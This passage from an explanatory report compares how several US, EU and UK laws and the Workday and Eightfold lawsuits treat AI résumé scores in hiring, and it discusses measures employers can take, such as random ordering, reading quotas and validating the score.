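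The regulations cover the payroll software because it clearly facilitates a human decision, however many applications the recruiter opens. Employers may use covered software, but they violate the regulations if it discriminates, which includes putting a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. A court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers also have to keep the system's data for four years, which should make it easier to check later what effect the score had.

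The state's privacy agency took nearly the opposite approach. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

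Under these rules, the same list could contain two kinds of decision. The recruiter analysed the résumés of the top 40 and could have invited any of them, so those decisions involved a human if the recruiter understood the score. For the other 360, the recruiter analysed nothing besides their order. Seeing their scores on the screen isn't the same as analysing them alongside each applicant's experience, though the employer might argue that the recruiter saw every score and chose to stop.

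The privacy rules took effect on 1 January 2026 and gave businesses that already used such technology until 1 January 2027 to comply. They apply to larger businesses, which will have to explain the technology to applicants beforehand and tell them on request how it was used in their case. Applicants can also opt out, unless the employer uses the hiring tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer has to be able to support its claim to this exception, and much of the evidence on compatibility scores concerns résumés, not job performance.

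### Illinois and Colorado

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. It also prohibits them from using zip codes as a proxy for those groups. The ban on discriminatory effects sets no threshold for how much the AI must contribute to a decision, so the payroll employer would violate it if its sorted list had such an effect, whether or not the recruiter had the final say.

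The Act also requires employers to give notice that they use AI for these purposes. Because the Act refers to notifying an "employee", it is unclear how far the duty extends to the 400 applicants, most of whom will never become employees. The Act makes the state's Department of Human Rights responsible for writing detailed rules on notice.

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass comprehensive AI legislation, but on 14 May 2026, before the law took effect, its governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Other discrimination laws still apply.

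The new trigger is whether automated technology "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision, such as one about hiring. In the ordinary sense of the words, a ranking that determined which 40 of 400 applications the recruiter read materially influenced who got an interview. An applicant can meet this test more easily than New York City's, because influence can be material without outweighing everything else. Cases in which the recruiter reads every application but sees the score beside it will be harder to decide.

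According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026), people will be entitled to disclosures, an explanation after an unfavourable outcome, correction of errors and meaningful human review. If a recruiter stopped reading after the 40th applicant, an honest explanation to the applicant ranked 300th would have to include that fact. Correction may come too late for an applicant whose payroll certificate the parser missed, if the employer fills the vacancy before the applicant learns of the error.

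The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will cover decisions made on or after that date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

### Federal discrimination law

No general federal statute in the United States distinguishes software that assists a decision from software that makes one. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits an employment practice that "causes a disparate impact", meaning it disadvantages people of a particular race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but an applicant can still win if the employer refuses to adopt an equally suitable alternative that does less harm.

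An applicant could identify the practice in the example as sorting by score and reading only the top. In the earlier example with two groups of 200, 28 people from one group and 12 from the other reached the top 40. To defend a difference that large, the employer would have to show that high scorers are better suited to payroll work. The 12 hours saved would explain why the recruiter stopped reading, but not why the applicants were in that order.

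The 1978 Uniform Guidelines define a selection procedure as any measure or procedure, including informal methods, that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. If ranking has a greater adverse impact than a simple pass mark would, the employer needs enough evidence of validity to justify the ranking itself. The guidelines also allow, in some cases, a ranking that leaves people below a certain score with little or no chance of a job, but the employer should consider the adverse impact of that cutoff.

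Federal support for this approach has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and that September the EEOC moved to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, as they have in the case against Workday, but they have less official help, and the planned rescission of the EEOC's guidelines would remove a convenient set of standards to cite.

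### Opening every application for a few seconds

Suppose the employer reads these laws and tells the recruiter to open all 360 remaining applications for five seconds each before rejecting them. This takes half an hour, and the log then shows that a person opened each one.

The AI Act classification wouldn't change, since it depends on the system's purpose. The result under Title VII, Illinois law and California's civil-rights regulations wouldn't change either, because the same people would get interviews. Under the GDPR and the UK test, a regulator could reasonably call the half-hour review a rubber stamp. California's privacy rules require analysis, which hardly anyone can do in five seconds per résumé.

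This employer could more easily argue that it falls outside New York City's definition. It could claim that the recruiter considered other factors for every applicant and gave those factors more weight than the score. An inspector who knew only that the recruiter had opened every application would struggle to disprove this. Time stamps would help the inspector, as would a record of how many low-ranked applicants the recruiter invited.

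If a recruiter spent two minutes actually reading each résumé, the employer would have a good case under the GDPR, the UK law, California's privacy rules and Local Law 144 that a person made the decisions, provided the recruiter didn't simply defer to the score. Colorado's law might still apply, because a visible score can materially influence someone who reads every résumé.

The table gives the position in December 2026 for the original example, in which the recruiter opens only 40 applications.

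| Law and date | Trigger | Result for the example | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, in force | A decision "based solely on automated processing"; under SCHUFA, a score on which others draw strongly | Probably 360 automated decisions, which need an exception | Whether the recruiter's choice of stopping point counts as human involvement |
| EU AI Act, duties from 2 December 2027 | A system intended for recruitment or selection | High-risk, however many applications the recruiter reads | Which changes bring an existing product under the Act |
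| UK data-protection law, amended February 2026 | "No meaningful human involvement" | Probably 360 automated decisions, allowed with safeguards | How much reading the ICO's code will require |
| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | "Substantially assist or replace", in one of three ways | Arguably covered by the first two parts of the definition | Whether leaving an application unopened is screening |
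| California civil-rights regulations, since 1 October 2025 | "Facilitates human decision making" | Covered, but unlawful only if it discriminates | Whether the employer can justify any unequal effect |
| California privacy rules, compliance by 1 January 2027 | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Probably covered for the 360, but not for the 40 | Whether seeing a ranked list counts as analysing it |
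| Illinois Human Rights Act, since 1 January 2026 | AI use with a discriminatory effect | Unlawful if the list has that effect | Whether all applicants must receive notice |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | "Materially influence" | Probably covered | How much influence is material, and whether xAI's lawsuit delays the law |
| Title VII, in force | A practice that "causes a disparate impact" | Open to challenge if groups fare unequally | What standards courts will use if the EEOC rescinds its guidelines |

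## How courts have treated scores and rankings

US rulings on hiring scores come mostly from one lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, which job applicant Derek Mobley filed in federal court in California in February 2023. A central dispute is whether software makes a recommendation when it labels an applicant "low" and shows that label to a recruiter. The case has not gone to trial, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Rita Lin's rulings so far concern which claims may continue and which applicants may join.

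Mobley alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday, and that all of them turned him down. In several cases the rejection came within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Four other applicants over 40 said they had each submitted hundreds of applications and got almost no interviews.

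Records like these are weak evidence by themselves. If each job had 400 applicants and one hire, someone with an average chance each time would have a 78% probability of getting no job from 100 applications. The plaintiffs therefore rely on disparate impact, a pattern across many applicants. They have to show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that the practice caused the disparity. The Spokesman-Review reported that Lin dismissed their claims of intentional discrimination.

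### The tools in the case

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) discusses two Workday tools. One of them, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to extract skills from the job posting and the application, and reports how well they match. The employer sees a label of "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". Customers who subscribe to Workday's recruiting software can turn the feature on or off.

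The other tool is the Workday Assessment Connector. The plaintiffs allege that it uses machine learning to detect when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group, and then recommends fewer such candidates. This would be an extreme case of a model learning from past decisions. Workday's lawyers told the court that the connector only links employers to other companies' AI features, but they introduced no evidence for this.

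*Order Re Hiredscore Dispute* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, July 2025) brought HiredScore, another set of recruiting features that Workday sells, into the case. Its Spotlight feature measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and its Fetch feature searches for past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. People whom Fetch overlooks don't receive a rejection, because they never applied for the new job, which makes this kind of exclusion especially hard for them to notice.

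### The vendor as the employer's agent

Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that rejected him, so he first had to show that federal discrimination law could apply to a software vendor. Lin rejected his theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But on 12 July 2024 she held that Workday could be liable under his other theory, as an agent of its customers, a ruling that Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) calls a landmark.

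An agent in this sense is someone to whom an employer has delegated part of its job as an employer. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers delegated traditional hiring functions to its software, including rejecting applicants. Lin found this plausible because the software allegedly did more than apply the employer's criteria "in a rote way" and took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

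She also refused to treat the software differently from a human decision-maker, even though no person at Workday read the applications. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* (2024) quotes her reasoning that such a distinction would "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Her ruling stressed the software's alleged role at the stage that determines who gets a "foot in the door" for an interview. In the payroll example, 360 of the 400 applicants drop out at that stage.

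The EEOC had supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss, citing guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. When ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The ruling therefore didn't establish that any employer had delegated its decisions to Workday.

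### Whether a "low" label denies a recommendation

Mobley next asked to notify other applicants so they could join his age discrimination claim. Federal age discrimination law allows this through a collective action, which covers only people who opt in. On 16 May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations".

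Workday argued that this group had no members because the company "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" applicants' likelihood of success in a role, and so could not have denied anyone a recommendation.

Lin cited Workday's description of Candidate Skills Match as determining how closely an applicant's skills match a job, and its website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". Workday seemed to assume that software recommends nobody if it can't reject people without the employer's participation. She answered that Mobley's claim was about participating in the decision, which covers more than automatic rejection. Even if Workday's AI could not reject anyone on its own, an applicant with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation.

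Under her definition, an applicant was denied a recommendation if all of the following are true:

1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The prospective employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

The definition doesn't require the recruiter to have followed the label, or even looked at it. This makes it easier for applicants to join, because almost none of them could know what a recruiter did with a score. To win, they will still have to connect the tools to the disparity, and an employer's records of which applications its recruiters opened could then become important evidence.

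### Which labels count

The definition does not specify which results count as a recommendation. Lin asked whether anything less than "strong" is a denial, and told the parties to negotiate which "rank, score, or grouping" qualifies. The phrase "recommendation to hire" makes this harder to settle, because a label given at the screening stage rarely justifies more than an interview.

The answer changes the size of the group considerably. Suppose Candidate Skills Match labels 60 of the 400 payroll applicants strong, 100 good, 140 fair and 100 low, and the recruiter opens 40 applications, all labeled strong. The table does not include the applicants' ages.

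| Labels that count as a recommendation | Applicants denied one | Unread applicants not denied one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 340 | 20 |
| Strong and good | 240 | 120 |
| Strong, good and fair | 100 | 260 |

None of these lines matches the point where the recruiter stopped. Even under the strictest one, 20 strong applicants got a recommendation although nobody opened their applications. If the recruiter had read all 400, a "fair" applicant could still have been denied a recommendation after careful consideration. Treating every rank below 40 as a denial would fit the recruiter's behaviour better, but it would require data on how far down the ranking the recruiter read for each vacancy.

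### The spreadsheet on the other side of the line

Lin also described software that would not make Workday liable as an agent. If Workday screened applicants only by criteria the employer had specifically chosen, its software would be no different from a spreadsheet. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort people by age and refused to interview anyone above a cutoff, the employer would be the one blatantly discriminating. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, explains that the spreadsheet is not an agent because nobody has delegated any responsibility to it.

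For the vendor, who supplied the criteria therefore matters more than how automatic the rejection was. If the employer wrote a knockout rule that instantly removes everyone without a payroll certificate, the software that applies it is treated like a spreadsheet. A "low" label can be treated differently, even if it removes nobody, because Workday's AI produced the assessment.

Many systems combine criteria set by the employer with scores calculated by the vendor's model. If an employer sets a threshold of 60 on such a score, the model still determines who falls below it, so comparing the software to a spreadsheet probably wouldn't protect the vendor. An employer that filters out employment gaps of more than six months, as many did in the Harvard and Accenture study, sets the criterion itself. If a model learned to mark down the same gaps, it would be harder to argue that the software was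 carrying out the employer's instructions.

### Why differences between applicants did not stop the case

Workday argued that employers use its features differently and that applicants vary too much in their qualifications to sue together. Some applicants who wanted to join the suit didn't meet the minimum requirements for every job, and some had received interviews or offers.

Lin considered these differences manageable at a preliminary stage because whether the AI disadvantages people over 40 is a question about the system as a whole. Similarly, a company's promotion policy can be discriminatory overall even if some regions show no gap. Workday could still show later that its AI doesn't work uniformly, or that any disparity comes from employers' preferences.

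Applicants who want a court order to stop the practice don't have to prove that they would have got the job, because their injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Most applicants are rejected under any system, so requiring that proof would exclude nearly everyone. Qualifications could still matter for damages, which Lin suggested deciding for each applicant after a decision on liability.

Preliminary certification requires little more than plausible allegations, and its only effect is to let the court authorise a notice to people who may want to join the case. Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, and that the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that if discrimination was widespread, that was no reason to keep applicants from hearing about the case.

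### Notice to applicants who don't know what scored them

Workday can see which customers have enabled AI features, but it didn't want to disclose its customer list. Judge Lin acknowledged in the *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) that disclosure could harm the company, and proposed that people joining the case enter employers' names themselves. The court approved a notice plan on 2 December 2025, according to a case summary by Charap and Houri (2023, later updated). *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks, gives 7 March 2026 as the deadline to opt in.

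Infobae reports that more than 15,000 people joined and that an order of 7 October 2026 confirmed the number. Applicants usually know where they applied but not whether the employer had switched on Candidate Skills Match or Spotlight. Some of the 15,000 probably applied only to employers that used neither, which is one of Workday's main arguments.

### The March and June 2026 rulings

In November 2025, Mobley asked to add three named plaintiffs, along with claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin allowed the amendment, and Workday moved to dismiss parts of the new complaint.

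Her order of 6 March 2026 attracted more attention than it deserved. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing sums up its effect as "not much, carry on". The plaintiffs hadn't explained how their California claims were connected to the state, so the court gave them another chance. It also allowed one of them, Jill Hughes, to rewrite her disability claim.

The ruling of 22 June 2026 matters more for vendors. The California claims could now proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters in the state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Under California law, Workday would be liable for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not the employer is also liable. The state's law could also protect applicants elsewhere. Lin rejected Workday's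 argument that the law doesn't apply to people outside California who seek jobs in other states and countries, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*.

Lin also let Hughes argue that software can screen out people with disabilities by using indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave or gaps in employment. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. For the same reason, she struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

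### The plaintiffs' statistics

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes based on race, sex, age and disability. They argued that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). The classes could include millions of people.

Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that, according to the motion, the plaintiffs' experts found a disparity of more than 18 standard deviations in rejections of Black applicants, more than 15 for women, and more still for Black women. The court hasn't ruled on the plaintiffs' calculations.

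Such figures practically rule out chance, but they don't show how large a gap is, because the number of standard deviations grows with the number of applicants. Suppose 5% of one group and 4.25% of another advance, with 500,000 people in each group. The gap is about 18 standard deviations, but the impact ratio is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. With 2,000 people in each group, a gap of 18 standard deviations could mean that 50% of one group and 22.5% of the other advance, for a ratio of 0.45. A significance test also doesn't show what caused the gap.

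The plaintiffs also cite rejections that came quickly, at night or on weekends as signs that no human reviewed the application. This timing is suggestive, but a knockout rule that the employer wrote can also reject someone at night. And a rejection sent during business hours six weeks later may be part of a batch that the recruiter never opened. Logs showing which applications recruiters opened would be much better evidence.

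### Workday's defence

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse class certification and break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine, job by job, whether an employer had delegated anything.

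Workday also disputes that its tools are a single system. Two different companies built Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, Workday says most of its customers have never used Candidate Skills Match. If correct, these facts seriously weaken the theory of a single policy, which Lin had accepted only provisionally.

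Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age claim. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages. In 2025 Lin expected that age could be estimated from graduation years or work history. Without such an estimate, the plaintiffs would struggle to show a disparity against people over 40.

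Workday also makes a weaker argument from the plaintiffs' declarations, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, whatever software the employer uses. A tool that cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 2% to 1% would barely increase the number of rejections. Only a comparison of interview rates, with enough applications in each group, could show a difference.

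Workday publicly calls the claims false. It says customers keep full control of hiring, its tools make no hiring decisions, and it tests them for harm to protected groups. It also says its technology considers only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age. This last point is a better defense against a claim of intentional discrimination than against one of disparate impact, because qualifications can differ between groups and may matter little for the job. Customers probably do keep control in the sense that recruiters can open any application, but recruiters may leave many unopened, as the payroll recruiter did with 360.

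Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, Workday wants her to dismiss without prejudice the claims of those who joined, which would leave them free to sue individually. Few would find that practical, since they may not know whether any software scored them. Applicants who sue employers can run into the same difficulty. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions which show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without a court deciding whether the employer used AI.

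### Eightfold and the score as a consumer report

A newer lawsuit doesn't depend on who made the decision. On 20 January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a hiring-software company whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron. They rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that regulates credit bureaus and background-check firms. They don't have to prove that the score discriminates or that an employer followed it.

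The plaintiffs suing Eightfold argue that its "Match Score" is a consumer report, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). They say Eightfold collects information about applicants from several sources and uses it to predict, on a scale from 0 to 5, how likely each person is to succeed in the job. They allege that these sources include social media profiles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the software also allegedly labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before a human reviews the application.

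If a court agreed, Eightfold would have duties much like those of a credit bureau. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* lists the requirements that the plaintiffs say Eightfold ignored, including disclosure, authorisation and a way to dispute errors. But as under Colorado's new law, a correction could come too late to get the applicant an interview.

The plaintiffs also allege that employers may never review lower-ranked applicants, according to TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. The ranking would then filter out applicants in practice, but that filtering isn't the legal basis of the suit, because a report can be inaccurate or undisclosed even if a recruiter reads every application.

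Eightfold replies that it is not a consumer reporting agency. Its motion to dismiss, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), argues that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information applicants provide for employers' internal use. TechTarget's opinion piece takes a similar view, comparing Eightfold to a database software company, which doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in its product.

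Much of this dispute depends on where the information comes from. If Eightfold only processes the résumés that people send to an employer, the comparison with database software is fairly good, although a database doesn't usually predict who will succeed. If it adds data it gathered elsewhere, it looks more like a background-check firm. TechTarget's article relies partly on Eightfold's public materials, which it acknowledges are not sworn evidence and don't describe every customer's setup.

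Eightfold moved the case to federal court on 2 March 2026, according to AI CERTs, and in April asked the court to dismiss it. The court seems not to have published a ruling on the request by December 2026.

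## How to change the process, or treat the score openly as a filter

The dispute over Workday is partly about what its scores were for. An employer can settle that question in advance. It can either keep the score informational and organise the work so that a person judges every applicant, or accept that the score selects people and hold it to the standards of any other selection test. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the UK regulator gives employers much the same choice. The firm expects many large recruiters to accept that they make automated decisions, because giving a person a genuine role in each one is often impractical.

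Only an employer whose recruiters can read every application can adopt the first policy in full. Other employers can adopt parts of it to make the result depend less on the score.

### Narrow knockout rules before any scoring

A few knockout rules can shorten the list before the software scores anyone. Suppose 120 of the 400 payroll applicants lack the required certificate. Removing them leaves 280 applications and cuts the reading time from 13 hours and 20 minutes to 9 hours and 20 minutes.

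A rule is narrow enough to use as a filter if the hiring manager would refuse to interview anyone who fails it, however good the rest of the application. "Three years' experience" doesn't pass this test if the manager would interview someone with two and a half. If a rule requires a certificate, the application form should ask about it directly, because a rule that relies on the parsed résumé also removes people whose certificate the parser missed.

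These rules are easy to set up, but they reject people without human judgement, and employers tend to add more of them over time. Every few months, an employer could read ten of the applications each rule rejected to see whether that rule still makes sense.

### A first judgement before the score appears

The ATS can hide the score until the recruiter has read the résumé and recorded "yes", "maybe" or "no" with a short reason. It then shows the score, and the recruiter takes a second look at any application where the score conflicts with their answer. If that happens with ten of 40 applications, the second look takes about 20 minutes in total.

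This also gives the employer a record of what the recruiter thought before seeing the score, which an ordinary agreement rate doesn't provide. If recruiters who disagree with the score usually change their judgment to match it, they are probably deferring to it. The experiments on deference didn't test a delayed score, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

The measure fails if the list is still in score order, because a recruiter can guess that the applicant at the top scored well. It also doesn't help applicants whose résumés the recruiter never opens.

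### Random order, with or without bands

Changing the default sort solves that problem only if the new order is fair. Reading applications in order of arrival is also a filter, and it favours people who saw the advertisement first or had software apply for them. A payroll officer who finds the posting on the fifth day may have no chance.

Random order avoids this and also spreads the effects of reading order across applicants. The Behavioural Insights Team, a UK consultancy, asked about 150 online reviewers to rate job applicants' answers to work-related questions from one to five stars. Each reviewer saw the anonymised answers in a different random order. The average rating was 3.35, but answers read first averaged 3.52. That difference equals the gap between the 12th-ranked candidate, who was on the borderline for an interview, and the 29th. An average answer also got a higher rating when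 it followed a very poor one.

The consultancy recommends randomising the order in which each reviewer sees applicants. The hiring platform it spun out already does this, so it had an interest in the result. With several reviewers, the effects of lucky and unlucky positions partly cancel out. With only one, each applicant's rating still depends partly on luck, though no type of applicant benefits systematically.

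The main drawback is extra reading if the score contains useful information. Bands are a compromise in which the recruiter starts with the "strong" band, but the software shuffles the applicants within it. If the band has 60 applicants and the recruiter reads 40 résumés, each résumé has a two-in-three chance of being read, whether it scored 83 or 95.

The bands need to be wide compared with the error in the scores. If rescoring the same résumé can change its score by five points, three-point bands still rank candidates on differences smaller than the error. Even wide bands have cutoffs, so a candidate just below "strong" may go unread. The software also has to keep the shuffled order fixed for each recruiter so they don't lose their place, and lock the sort menu or at least log its use.

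### A reading quota from every band

A quota requires the recruiter to read some applications that the score would have left unread. Suppose the recruiter reads 20 extra applications, at a cost of 40 minutes. If a share q of the unread applicants are qualified and the software draws n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 15% and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. The table shows how the result changes when fewer of the 360 unread applicants are qualified.

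| Qualified share of the unread | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found | Qualified people still unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 96% | 3 | 51 |
| 5% | 64% | 1 | 17 |
| 1% | 18% | 0.2 | 3 |

With the quota, the employer will probably find somebody good, but the last column shows that any particular applicant in the unread pile has only a one-in-eighteen chance of having their résumé read. The quota therefore helps the employer more than it helps the applicant in 300th place.

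Drawing five applications from each of four bands ensures that even the lowest band gets some attention. This changes the 96% somewhat, depending on which bands contain the qualified people. An employer can learn almost nothing about the score from five low-band applications for one vacancy, but 20 vacancies would provide 100 such applications. If four of those 100 applicants were qualified, the true share in the low band would probably be between 2% and 10%.

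Quotas fail when the recruiter has already filled the eight interview places and only skims the extra applications. The recruiter should read them before sending any invitations. For a recruiter with 13 vacancies, the extra reading adds up to 8 hours and 40 minutes, which the employer has to take from other work.

A quota also doesn't make the whole process informational. If a person reviews the top 40 applications and 20 from the quota, the other 340 still get no human review. The ICO says employers must apply meaningful human involvement consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage.

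### Time, authority and honest rejections

Recruiters should be able to invite a low-scoring applicant without asking a manager first. If the employer wants written reasons, it should ask for them whether the recruiter follows the score or departs from it.

Recruiters also need to handle fewer vacancies, because authority to overrule the score is little use to someone who has no time to find a reason to do so. A recruiter who can spend 20 hours a week reading could read every application for six vacancies like the payroll one in four weeks. With 13 vacancies, the employer would have to hire another recruiter, wait longer or accept that many applications go unread.

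Finally, the employer can stop rejecting unopened applications in bulk. The ATS can instead give them a separate status, such as "not reviewed", and email the applicants that the employer filled the job before reading their applications. This costs almost nothing and keeps the records accurate. It doesn't get anyone an interview, but the employer could offer to consider the same applications for its next payroll vacancy. A ban on bulk rejection can also backfire if recruiters respond by opening each application for a few seconds.

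### The case for letting an algorithm select

All these measures are based on the assumption that a recruiter's judgement is worth protecting. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, give reasons to doubt this. They analysed 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs such as consulting and data science. The company received about 200 applications per opening and rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage. It assigned applications to recruiters at random, so differences between the recruiters' decisions didn't come from differences between their applicants.

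After allowing for the type of job, its level and its location, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th, so an applicant's chance of an interview depended heavily on who read the résumé. Applicants passed by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired after their interviews than those passed by lenient ones. Among everyone interviewed, the features that appealed to recruiters had almost no relation to who got hired.

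Software at least applies the same criteria to the 300th application as to the first. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Cowgill in which a machine-learning résumé screener chose candidates better than human reviewers did and raised interview rates for nontraditional candidates. The public may also object less than employers expect. In the ICO's research, people were generally comfortable with automation that filters CVs, though they were wary of profiling such as online behavioural assessments.

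If recruiters can read only 40 of 400 applications, some filter will exclude the other 360. A score that brings more qualified people to the top is a better filter than application date, and arguably a fairer one. But the employer has to show that its score does this. Consistent scoring isn't enough evidence, because software can make the same mistake about every applicant.

### A model that explores

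Li and colleagues also compared the recruiters with two models. The first, an ordinary prediction model, used past interviews to learn which applicants were likely to receive and accept an offer, and it favoured people who resembled earlier successful applicants. Unlike many commercial models, it didn't copy the recruiters' choices of whom to interview, so it could avoid some of their mistakes.

The second model made the same kind of prediction but added a bonus for applicants it knew little about:

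score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × unfamiliarity

Unfamiliarity is larger when an applicant's background differs more from the backgrounds in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 0.30 and an unfamiliarity of 0.02, and another has 0.25 and 0.05. Their scores are 0.339 and 0.348, so the second ranks higher. Once that person's outcome is added to the training data, the unfamiliarity bonus for similar applicants shrinks. If those applicants do badly, the model selects fewer of them.

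| | Recruiters | Prediction model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of selected applicants who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Both models did much better than the recruiters on the company's own measure of quality. The prediction model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, while the exploring model more than doubled it. These groups made up about 13% of all applicants. The exploring model's hiring rate was about five percentage points lower than the prediction model's. An employer can therefore improve on its present recruiters without using a model that keeps selecting the same types of people.

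Li and colleagues used old records, and recruiters had interviewed only some of the people the models would have chosen, so the researchers estimated the others' results from similar applicants who did get interviews. Two further checks supported ranking the models above the recruiters, but no live trial has confirmed the figures of 32% and 27%. "Quality" here means that the company's managers wanted to hire the applicant and the applicant accepted. There was too little data on later job performance to tell whether the models found better workers.

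A model that explores still needs to be checked for unequal effects. Asian applicants made up 58% of the pool and 57% of those the recruiters selected, but 43% of those the exploring model selected. Based on rounded shares, the model selected Asian applicants at less than half the rate of Black applicants. The recruiters had selected Black applicants at about half the rate of White applicants. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, Black and Hispanic applicants made up 14% of those selected, still above the recruiters' level, and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly.

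### Validating the score as a selection test

An employer that uses the score to select applicants should first find out whether it predicts how well people do the job. For payroll officers, the employer could compare scores with the number of pay errors each officer makes in the first six months, or with ratings from supervisors who don't know the scores.

Most employers hire too few people to measure the correlation between scores and results precisely. With 30 hires, the margin of error is about 0.38 when the true correlation is near zero, so a useful correlation of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. With 200 hires, the margin falls to about 0.14. The employer also has results only for the people it hired, almost all of them from the top of the list.

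A little exploration helps with the second problem. Suppose the employer keeps six of the eight interview places for the 40 highest scorers and gives two to acceptable applicants whom the recruiter finds in a random sample of the rest. The interviewers don't know which group each person came from. After 20 vacancies, they have seen 120 people from the top and 40 from further down. If 50% of the first group and 20% of the second pass, the gap of 30 points is twice its margin of error, and the score adds information that the recruiter doesn't get from reading the résumés. If the two groups pass at similar rates, the employer has little reason to choose interviewees by score. The drawback is that, if the score is good, some of the 40 places given to lower scorers would have gone to stronger candidates.

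Vendors may offer other evidence, such as high accuracy on a ranking task that uses old data. Zhao and Wei argue that this is evidence only of performance on that task, not of whether an employer made better hires.

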